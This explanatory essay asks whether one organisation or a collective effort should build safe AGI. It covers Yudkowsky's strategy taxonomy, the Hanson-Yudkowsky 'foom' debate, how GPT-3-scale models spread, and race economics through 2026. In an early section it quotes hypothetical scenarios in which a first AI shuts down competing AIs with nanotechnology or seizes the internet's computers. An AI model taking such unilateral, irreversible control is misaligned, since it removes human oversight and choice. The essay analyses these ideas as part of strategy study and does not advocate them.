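# Whether one group can build safe AGI or a broad collective effort is needed

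## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers who expect such a system to be powerful, and possibly dangerous, have argued since at least the mid-2000s about who should build it. Some have hoped for a single-group route, in which one capable and careful organisation builds the first AGI and makes it safe largely by its own effort. Others favour a collective effort, meaning any arrangement in which safety depends on work or restraint by many parties. For instance, rival developers might share research or follow common rules, or governments might pool the work in a joint project.

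### Basic terms

The definition of AGI is imprecise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its subject as AI that is "smart, cross-domain, human-plus-equivalent, self-improving". Self-improvement matters most for what follows. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, who wrote the paper, trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". A system could do most intellectual work as well as people do without causing an intelligence explosion, so it helps to keep the two ideas separate.

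Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Older texts use the word "friendly" for a closely related aim. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He compared the task to civil engineering, where an engineer only has to design one bridge that she can say will carry thirty tons, not predict how an arbitrary structure will behave. He thought people could survive not knowing how to build a friendly AI, as long as the builders recognized that they didn't know. He worried about a team that combines working algorithms without deeply understanding how they behave together, and expects the result to be friendly anyway.

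Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) while keeping the basic method the same. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is an organisation whose best model is, or nearly is, the most capable in existence. A capability race is competition in which each developer gains by reaching a more capable system before the others. The motive is not only commercial. In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky observed that AGI researchers take very seriously the prospect of someone else getting there first, because they can picture the headline. He compared this fear with his own earlier attitude, when he accepted in theory that an AI might turn out badly but never emotionally believed it.

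### Everyone, most people, or one group

In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone. A majority strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the states in the United Nations. A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task.

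Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, though people still propose them. He thought majority strategies sometimes work for people who have decades to spend. They have to start a movement, get policymakers to notice it, and then defeat the opposition, and each stage depends partly on luck. History books make this look easier than it is because they focus on the movements that had some effect and leave out the many that had none. A local strategy is easier, since a hundred million dollars is hard to raise but far easier to get than global political change.

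A local strategy is easier to carry out, but it can succeed only if AI has certain properties. Yudkowsky described four cases, which differ in how much damage a single AI could do and what friendly AIs could do about it.

| Could one unfriendly AI cause a global catastrophe by itself? | What could friendly AIs do? | What safety would then take |
|---|---|---|
| No, at least not the first one | A majority of them could protect people against an unfriendly minority | A majority strategy |
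| No, at least not the first one | Even one, working with human institutions, could hold off any number of unfriendly ones | An easy local strategy |
| Yes, once it passes some key threshold | The first to pass that threshold could stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, or find some other way to keep people safe | A difficult local strategy |
| Yes, despite the efforts of friendly AIs | None could stop researchers from building one AI after another | A unanimous strategy, which Yudkowsky thought impossible |

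He planned for the third case, which he summarized as "The first AI must be friendly." Its attraction is that somebody has to solve the problem only once, in one place, but they have to do so at the first attempt and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. He wrote that in the fourth case people would be dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs came up.

The third case depends on a first-mover effect, in which the first mind to cross the threshold determines the future even if its rivals are close behind. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its nearest competitor, develops nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses its new tools to shut the competitor down. In another, the first AI to take over the computers on the internet prevents every other AI from using them.

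His third illustration is about self-improvement. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements. A chain that begins with one improvement then dies out after about 1,667 in all, because 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … equals 1/0.0006. If the average is 1.0006 instead, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky rightly called this difference qualitative, but crossing the threshold of 1 does not determine how fast the AI improves. At 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds, which takes roughly three years if a round lasts a day and under twenty minutes if it lasts a second. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI goes from the threshold to superintelligence within weeks, which requires short rounds or a multiplier well above one. Otherwise, rivals have time to catch up, and it is much less clear that the first AI decides everything.

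Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, though he admitted that he had no precise theory from which to calculate this. He also had reasons to prepare for a jump even if one wasn't certain. AIs that develop faster are technically harder to handle, so a design that works for fast development should also work for slow development, but not the reverse. Jumps are also counterintuitive, so people tend to make the more comfortable assumption of slow growth and choose looser designs to match. He thought that if no jump came, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs friendly.

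The bridge comparison is persuasive about engineering, but I think it is weaker about strategy, because one group's preparations can change what other groups do. If a group hurries towards AGI to be first and its rivals hurry in response, a world where growth turns out to be slow ends up worse off than if the group had never tried. A race could therefore break Yudkowsky's own condition that a strategy must not leave people worse off if the jump doesn't happen.

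He also didn't think that money alone would make a local strategy work. He wrote that everyone would be much safer if many researchers and a lot of funding could solve the problem, but he doubted that they could. He expected early funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project to mostly add noise, because scientists would reword their grant applications to mention friendliness without any real interest in it. He wanted long-term grants for a few gifted young people who had taken up the problem on their own.

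### Three separate questions

People who argue about having one group build AGI often conflate three questions: whether the group could build it at all, whether the AGI would be safe, and whether the group would have the right to decide for everyone.

Suppose a company with three hundred employees and a rich backer builds an aligned AGI two years ahead of anybody else. The system does exactly what the directors intend, whether or not they are watching, and they use it to decide which countries may have an AGI of their own. Nobody outside the boardroom agreed to this, and building the system well does not give the directors the authority to do it. A treaty organisation could have the opposite problem, with every government's consent but a system it cannot control.

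An early discussion of the difference between a safe system and a rightful one took place on the forum LessWrong, under *Singletons rule ok*, a post about letting a single AI hold ultimate control. One commenter warned that a tyrant would sooner or later seize the controls and that freedom would then have little hope of revival. When the discussion turned to Lord Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt, someone replied that Acton was writing about humans and that keeping human corruptibility out of an AI is the easy part, but conceded that trusting the people who configure the AI is harder. That concession matters more than the point about Acton, because an incorruptible AI would still carry out the choices of the people who configured it.

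Experts disagree widely on safety alone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress above 10%. The paper's own survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper treats unfamiliarity as a cause of low concern, but it could equally be a result, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. Answers also vary with the survey's definition of AGI. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe also don't show whether having one builder or several would lower it.

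### The range of arrangements

There are more than two options, and actual proposals tend to mix them.

- One organisation could act alone. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) has Yudkowsky arguing that civilisation was not handling the friendliness of AI and summing up MIRI's mission as "just go do it".
- Several rivals could each build their own systems with nobody in charge of them all. Miller and Duettmann, in a paper from the Foresight Institute, come close to this position: they look for ways to reduce risk that avoid centralised solutions, and they open with James Madison's point that a government must be able to control itself as well as the governed.
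- Rivals could work under common rules. The experts who answered the survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) backed this strongly, with an average of 85.2% agreeing that AGI developers should follow each of 50 listed practices and 4.6% disagreeing.
- A single state could run a national project. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* makes the case that this may happen whether or not anyone recommends it, because the militaries of powerful countries are unlikely to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely.
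- Several states could run an international project, or at least govern the work jointly. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, argues for reaching a global framework in small steps, beginning with closer cooperation between regulators and moving gradually towards collective security.
- Nobody could build AGI until people know more. Yudkowsky now holds a version of this view: in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, he is quoted as wanting every AI developer shut down, with the law treating the more careful ones no differently from the rest.

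Support for common rules is less firm than the average suggests. It is easier to agree that every developer should test its models than to agree on what competitors owe each other. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, nearly 45% of respondents had no view on whether developers should notify other labs, one of the practices that would tie rivals together (28.9% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 15.8% did not know). An unusually large share, 17.9%, also answered "don't know" about one lab scrutinizing another.

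Yudkowsky appears at both ends of the list because he changed his mind about strategy. In the 2008 chapter he wrote that halting an undesirable technology tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible. A legal ban requires somewhat less than unanimity, since governments can enforce it on people who object. But it would still have to reach every developer able to build a dangerous system, and the difficulty of that depends on how many there are and how easily they can hide.

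Whether a single group could build AGI on its own also depends on what building it requires. A few people with modest equipment might be able to do it after a sudden insight, or it might take money, computers and staff on a scale that only a large coalition can muster. If the insight is enough, a small, careful group could be first, but so could a careless one unknown to regulators. If it takes massive resources, the group will need investors, chip suppliers and probably a government's goodwill before it can begin, and each of them will want a say in what it builds.

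## Small team or large industry: the old dispute and what GPT-3 showed

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that its builders would leave everyone else behind. MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities. In 2008 they could only argue from history and analogy. OpenAI gave them something closer to a test in May 2020, when it announced GPT-3, a language model made by enlarging an older one about a hundredfold.

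### The 2008 debate

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which picks a set of tools that help improve one another, spends millions on improving them, and keeps nearly all the results to itself. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He thought that tools do improve one another in bursts, but that the bursts usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

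Hanson then turned to Douglas Engelbart, who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for people who build tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse that the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. It is hard to think of a better head start in a technology that helps to improve itself. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

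Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison. He asked Hanson how Engelbart differed from earlier cases in which something had taken over the world, by which he meant the human brain rather than farming or industry. His own answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools may have made his programmers somewhat more productive, but they didn't improve the programmers' brains, which did most of the work. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would not have that limit, so a small project with a few deep insights into how thinking works could manage without Hanson's large community. Its AI would find the thousands of small insights itself. Hanson replied that he didn't see why earlier successes should help AIs more than they help human teams of toolmakers.

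The two men agreed on more than this suggests. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor ends up ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added several. The winner's margin grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when early wins make later ones more likely. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need inputs from each other. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced no single winner, and he took this as a good sign for the future. They disagreed about whether designing an AI comes down to a few large choices or many small ones, and whether whoever makes the right choices first can build on them before others copy them.

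If Yudkowsky was right, a handful of people with the right ideas could build the first AGI, possibly far ahead of anyone else. On Hanson's view, one or more large firms would build it, using parts and ideas bought from many others. The rest of the industry would soon have something nearly as good, so a single careful group could do much less for everyone's safety.

### MIRI's plan in 2013

MIRI acted on Yudkowsky's view. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he said MIRI would carry out its mission by gathering people who could map the theoretical problems between the present and a friendly AI, and finding the money to pay them. He said the AI did not have to come out of "MIRI's basement", but whichever project built it would need, from the first day, far more concern about safety than he saw in any existing project.

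He gave a technical reason for not just doing research and giving it to others. He had never had much hope that he could bring a set of results to an unrelated AGI project thirty years later and make its system safe. He argued that engineers who start from a safe architecture can leave room for components they understand less well, such as a vision system, because they know which parts can affect the AI's goals. If they start with a collection of powerful components, they probably can't add a safe architecture afterwards.

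The others in the room were less sure. Holden Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly aim to build its own friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or to produce public goods that any developer could use. Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development a builder can add safety. He thought building safety in from the start takes the least research but much more outreach.

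Luke Muehlhauser, who spoke for MIRI alongside Yudkowsky, said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is very different from a system designed for safety. If he was right, the careful project would be taking a slower route in a race that, by Yudkowsky's own reasoning, it had to win. It could win only with a large advantage in insight.

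Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about the machine learning of the day at its existing level of power. He said he would be much more worried if somebody ran the same algorithms on a "moon-sized computer". GPT-3 was a small step in that direction.

### An old method made larger

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection taken mostly from the internet. Surprisingly, GPT-3 could pick up new tasks, such as unscrambling anagrams or solving analogies, from a few examples in its prompt without further training, although nobody had designed it to do so. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described its design as an obsolete one from early 2018, which OpenAI had kept largely because the software already worked.

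The change was in the amount of computation. Gwern gives it as 3,640 petaflop/s-days (days of computing at a million billion operations a second), or about 3 × 10²³ operations. He put the cost of training at around $5 million in 2020 dollars. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by Ben Cottier with evidence up to November 2022, estimates $12 million for the final training run, with a 90% range from $5 million to $33 million. It estimates $49 million for all the computing, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. The $49 million figure matters more to anyone hoping to be first, since the first developer has to pay for those too.

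The returns to this spending followed a regular curve. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, Gwern uses the formula

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computation in petaflop/s-days and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much would give 1.24. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the loss by about 10%, and a developer who wants another cut of the same proportion has to pay for ten times as much again, unless better chips or methods bring the price down. Someone with a computer in a basement can't follow that curve for long.

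People usually date the deep learning revolution to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that a graduate student trained on two gaming graphics cards. Gwern puts the cost of such a machine at perhaps $1,500. Anyone who in 2008 pictured a few clever people overtaking the field with ordinary hardware was therefore very nearly right. But GPT-3, the comparable landmark eight years after AlexNet, cost thousands of times more.

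GPT-3 is stronger evidence against poorly funded teams than against small ones. Rethink Priorities estimates that the core group that developed and tested GPT-3 had 25 people. A team of that size can still do the work if somebody pays for the computers. To raise that money, OpenAI, which had been a pure nonprofit funded by donations, set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had said he would distrust an UberTool company that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't act like that. But scaling requires so much money that even people who believe in the plan have to talk to investors.

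GPT-3 required a bet as well as money. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI said of deep learning's earlier success that the ideas were all there, but people had lacked data, computing power and the conviction that putting them together would work. In Hanson's terms, that conviction is a single crucial choice, of the sort that widens a winner's margin. GPT-3 therefore gives Yudkowsky some support too, because one correct belief that most of the field rejected put a fairly small organisation ahead of much richer ones. But that belief was about what to spend money on, and the richer organisations had more to spend.

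### Would anyone follow?

Gwern thought that the other large laboratories would not follow OpenAI, at least for some time. Google Brain and DeepMind, then two separate Google laboratories, had the hardware, the budgets and the people, but in his view they lacked a vision. He described Google Brain as too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea. DeepMind, he said, believed that it had to work out the brain's algorithms piece by piece, and would only scale up a method that had already solved a hard problem. He called Facebook's laboratory irrelevant and uninterested, and he was unsure about the Chinese companies. He thought that all of them could copy GPT-3 fairly easily, but that they would not admit they had been wrong until it was too late to overtake OpenAI. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3 was announced, he noted that nobody had published a comparable model with even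 a tenth of its parameters.

He made the same case in online discussions that summer, and other participants attacked it from several directions.

One reply was that rivals would scale up anyway. A technology executive who sees a competitor's impressive new capability can ask why his own company lacks it without having a theory of intelligence, and the people running Google's laboratories were probably already arguing about it. The counterargument was that any car manufacturer could have concluded over the previous fifteen years that the future was electric, yet most were slow to act.

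Another participant doubted that OpenAI would keep its place. Google Brain had built a model eight times the size of GPT-2 in only about half a year, so a model with a trillion parameters might arrive before the end of 2020.

Others wondered whether Google might be right, since extra performance might not be worth the cost of training. One person put the chance of this at 30% or more over the next five years. Another replied that a company would still be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70%, given the chance to be first to market with a technology worth trillions.

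Unlike the other objections, the one about secrecy cast doubt on the evidence for everyone's view. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and could have trained an equally large model without announcing it. A company that thought it was close to AGI would have good reason to stay quiet. The secret system could also be something other than a language model, such as the algorithm that picks posts for Facebook's users or one that trades shares.

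Two participants tried to settle the Facebook case by estimating what a secret model would cost to run. They supposed that two billion people each saw 500 items a day, and that choosing an item cost as much as producing one token, or fragment of a word, with GPT-3, about $0.00006. The total would be $60 million a day. Facebook's advertising brought in about $191 million a day in 2019, so a model as costly to run as GPT-3 was conceivable, but one ten times as costly was not. The estimate is crude, but it limits how expensive a secret model could be if billions of people used it daily, since revenue would have to cover the cost of running it. The estimate does not apply to a model that a laboratory trains but does not put into use.

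One reader was uneasy about the conversation because OpenAI seemed more altruistic than a typical laboratory, and Gwern had in effect written a persuasive essay on why others should compete with it. The essay itself contains the best argument for that worry. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one secret about the atomic bomb which might have been kept was that it could be built. Wiener argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already halfway to it, and that the rest takes "merely a few years anywhere in the world". The essay also predicts that competitors would not act, which fits oddly with Wiener's argument.

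### What the rivals did

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. It trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, starting within weeks of Gwern's October remark that nobody had come close. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published its paper nine months earlier than it did. Google took about 18 months to pass GPT-3, with PaLM. Meta was the first to succeed in an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, publishing OPT-175B 23 months after OpenAI's announcement. By then other developers had made nine models of roughly GPT-3's type, which Cottier defines as text predictors of a standard design trained with at least 10²³ operations.

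Gwern was right that the leading rivals had the means. Cottier found that DeepMind and Google already had the necessary engineering skill, data and computing power well within reach, but were held back because they didn't realize that such models were useful and that scaling them up brought predictable gains. But Gwern badly overestimated how long this would hold them back. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that the people behind Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, before GPT-3 was public, and that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". They wanted the models for alignment research. Outsiders could not have learned any of this from DeepMind's publications.

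The people who said that others would scale anyway were closest to right. It is hard to say how much OpenAI's announcement hurried those others. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He also estimates that if OpenAI had kept both GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it quiet, another developer would have discovered one or the other about six months later. Both figures are educated guesses, but they suggest that OpenAI's rare conviction sped up progress by months. In 2020 Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race and thought it unlikely, but an editor's note from October 2025 now answers the question in his essay with "Roughly, yes."

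The participant who expected Google to overtake OpenAI predicted this too early, and nobody can yet say who will reach AGI first. In 2026, OpenAI still makes some of the strongest models, and a few rivals are close to it. Its head start of months did not decide who would win, though it may have helped OpenAI remain competitive.

Secrecy mattered, as the sceptic had feared. The public did not know about DeepMind's Gopher for most of 2021, although it already existed. GPT-3 was also secret at first. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training it in October 2019, seven months before the announcement. The follow-on lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its reproduction by others, was seven months counting from OpenAI's paper to DeepMind's finished model, but about fourteen counting from one finished model to the other. Neither figure measures OpenAI's lead over DeepMind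 at the end of 2020, because OpenAI kept working after it had GPT-3, and outsiders could see only what it chose to show.

### What slowed the others down

Rethink Priorities ranks access to computing power as the main obstacle for developers outside the top laboratories, and experience with training large models as the second. Lack of conviction was a smaller problem. In the average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times. Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the necessary ideas were public.

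The price fell quickly. Cottier compares the original with Meta's copy, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12m ($5m–$33m) | $1.7m ($1.5m–$2.3m) |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49m ($15m–$130m) | $6m ($4m–$10m) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

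Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which are up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI used. Free software helped too. Meta, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and two open research groups all built on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's published software for training large models. This roughly matches Hanson's prediction that small, useful improvements would accumulate in a community and everyone would draw on them.

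More money could also make up for less skill. Cottier estimates that with about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a team could afford failed runs and rented machines, and would need only about four people with a combined two years of relevant experience. Such a small team would still need the $10 million, and its model would be two years behind the frontier.

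Some groups found sponsors to cover the cost. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, wanted to replicate GPT-3 and first used free computing time from Google, but it was not enough. CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted someone to test its hardware, then gave the group more. EleutherAI trained a model with 20 billion parameters, using less than a third of GPT-3's computation. Sid Black, who did the most to train it, told Cottier that the group could probably have matched GPT-3 with more chips from CoreWeave, and later put the odds at 40–50%. French research agencies gave about €3 million of time on a public supercomputer to BLOOM, an open model started by the company Hugging Face. Sponsorship lets groups without money take part, but the sponsor decides how large a model they can train.

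Rethink Priorities ranks publicity above sponsorship among the factors that sped up the spread of these models. Interest jumped when people with early access to GPT-3 began posting on Twitter about what it could do, and most of the publicity did not come from OpenAI's paper. A developer that publishes its method quietly still draws attention to it when it lets people try the product.

By September 2022 Cottier was 85% confident that no university, independent group, very small company or government laboratory had built a publicly known model of this type alone. Each one came from a company with machine-learning research and more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with such a company. Using a finished model was far easier. He estimated that running BLOOM for a day, enough to produce 150 million words, cost about $240, and that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and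 equipment to run a similar model on their own. A small group could therefore study or misuse a frontier model long before it could build one.

The study follows one model over two and a half years, and Cottier said his probabilities for the wider claims would shift by about 20 percentage points on average if his cases didn't generalise. The study could also miss secret government projects. Still, on almost every point it could test, GPT-3 fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. GPT-3 did not improve itself, so the one point the study could not test was self-improvement, which Yudkowsky cared about most.

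### The dispute in its present form

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends the older scenario, which its subtitle calls "Brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, thinks people gave up on this picture too easily. He expects such a system to come from a method nobody has invented yet, rather than from today's language models. His main reason for believing the method exists is the human brain, which learns so much with so little.

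GPT-3 doesn't refute this, because Cottier's finding that computing power was the bottleneck holds for one way of building AI, and a different way could need much less. The record does give some idea of how large the discovery would have to be. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws showing that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. By Cottier's calculation, a model as good as GPT-3 then needed 15 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, and about a third of the computation. This insight came from a handful of people, and it put GPT-3's level within reach of groups like EleutherAI. But the large laboratories could use it too, on much larger budgets, and by then they were well past GPT-3. A threefold gain in efficiency that everyone shares leaves the richest developer in front, so Byrnes's argument requires a far larger one.

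He also needs the idea to work before anyone copies it, and the evidence on this point supports him better. DeepMind took seven months from OpenAI's announcement to produce a better model, even with the method in print and a similar effort already under way. No rival could react within the few weeks of the old scenario, however much hardware it had. If the rise took two years, the inventors would probably lose control of the idea, because a large company would hire them, buy them out or read their paper. The dispute therefore still depends on the speed of self-improvement, as it did in 2008.

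*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) takes the opposite position. It argues that even if progress is rapid, it is misleading to assume, as many do, that one firm will develop AGI and a few people will make the decisions. The history of GPT-3 supports the paper's point about development. GPT-3 depended on Nvidia's chips, a type of network that came from Google, and many years of other people's published research. Later models depended on all of this and on OpenAI's results.

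The part about decisions follows less easily, because thousands of firms can contribute to a product that one of them owns. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters, and for about two years anyone who wanted a similar model had to use OpenAI's service on its terms, get access to another company's model, or find several million dollars to train one. If AGI arrives in the same way, an entire industry will have built it, but one company's board may still decide for a while what it is used for.

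## How a capability race narrows the field

If one company's board may end up controlling AGI for a while, it matters how many companies are still competing by then. A capability race tends to reduce that number because the leading developers earn most of the money and can spend it on the chips and staff needed for the next model. But trailing developers can copy and borrow, and in 2026 several are only months behind.

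### How one model pays for the next

Because developers rely mainly on scaling, each generation tends to cost more than the last. AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. A developer with a popular model can put the income towards the next one. It can also show that income to investors, who have to cover the remaining cost, since research costs are the main reason AI companies don't yet make a profit.

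AI developers' computing budgets are very uneven. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI put together, and OpenAI spent even more. A company with more chips can test more ideas, and it also gains more from some of them, such as the transformer, which saves proportionally more computation in larger training runs.

Higher pay also attracts researchers. Ho estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

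The leaders also own the best models and can use them for research before anyone else can buy access to them. Ho thinks this advantage is at most noticeable so far, but expects it to grow within a few years. Unlike the leaders' other advantages, it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

### How many developers the market can carry

An example with invented numbers shows how rising costs can remove developers while sales are growing. Suppose n equally good developers share the industry's revenue R, and each must pay C for its next model. Each one takes in R/n, so it can carry on only if

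R/n ≥ C, or n ≤ R/C.

Suppose developers split the industry's revenue, R, equally. Let R be 100 and the cost of a model, C, be 30. Three developers take in about 33 each and cover their costs. A fourth would reduce each share to 25, which is less than the cost of a model. One generation later, revenue has grown to 150 but the cost of a model has doubled to 60. Three developers would now take in only 50 each, so one drops out and the other two take in 75 each. If revenue had also doubled, all three could have covered their costs.

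Real developers aren't equal, which makes it harder for the weaker ones to stay in the race. If the larger of the two survivors wins 65% of the 150, it takes in 97.5 and its rival takes in 52.5. Only the larger one can then pay 60, although both could if they split the market evenly.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, uses similar arithmetic to dispute the claim that economies of scale will inevitably leave a single AGI project. Forethought accepts that rising costs favour fewer projects, but not that only one can survive. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can take half the revenue and still make a profit. A single project might be cheaper overall, but a free market won't necessarily produce the cheapest arrangement. Competition might also produce enough innovation to make up for the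 duplicated spending.

The weak point is the assumption that total revenue stays the same when the second project arrives. Two companies with similar products usually cut prices to take each other's customers. In the invented example, a price war that reduced total revenue from 150 to 110 would leave each company with revenue of 55 and costs of 60. Forethought's condition therefore has to hold after prices have fallen, when it is harder to meet.

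The formula also leaves out anyone willing to lose money. Google can fund AI with advertising revenue, and an investor who expects AGI to be worth trillions may accept losses for years. Such funding can keep more developers going than R/C allows, but several of them might then disappear around the same time if investors lose patience.

### What helps the others keep up

A developer doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's research to catch up. Academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several rivals had similar models within months, sometimes using several times less computation.

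But a shortcut only helps the followers catch up if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. Ho doubts that copying methods does this. Even a company that understands a new method at once needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. The leader can also copy, most easily from rivals who publish. Staff move in both directions too. Some researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French developer Mistral AI, while others have left universities for the richest laboratories.

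Distillation, in the loose current sense of training a model on a large number of answers from a stronger one, favours followers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. About four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the computation a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

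Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scores 71.5%, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Leading developers can also withhold their strongest models or sell them only to chosen customers, which leaves rivals with no new models to distill.

AI is also getting cheaper quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its price was falling 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page on models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. This gives many people access to last year's frontier abilities, but it does much less for a newcomer who wants to lead, because the newcomer has to pay to develop the next frontier model.

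Open-weight models let newcomers start from a finished system, but only as long as someone keeps releasing them. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow "eventually". Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success.

Forethought also counts antitrust law among the obstacles to a single project. The law can stop the leading developers from buying each other, but it can't keep a developer in business if its share of revenue doesn't cover the cost of its next model. Forethought proposes a more direct remedy, though for a different danger, that one developer pulls irreversibly ahead. The leader would have to sell its rivals the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. This would limit its lead, at least as long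 as it reported its best model honestly.

### Who leads in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one scale, so that people can compare models from different years. OpenAI's GPT-4 took first place in March 2023 and kept it for about a year, as Epoch AI found. No model since has led for nearly as long. The institute's table, which runs to June 2026, gives this sequence of record scores from GPT-5 onwards:

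| Release | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only companies to have set the record since March 2023. Anthropic took it from GPT-4 in February 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, and in June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro.

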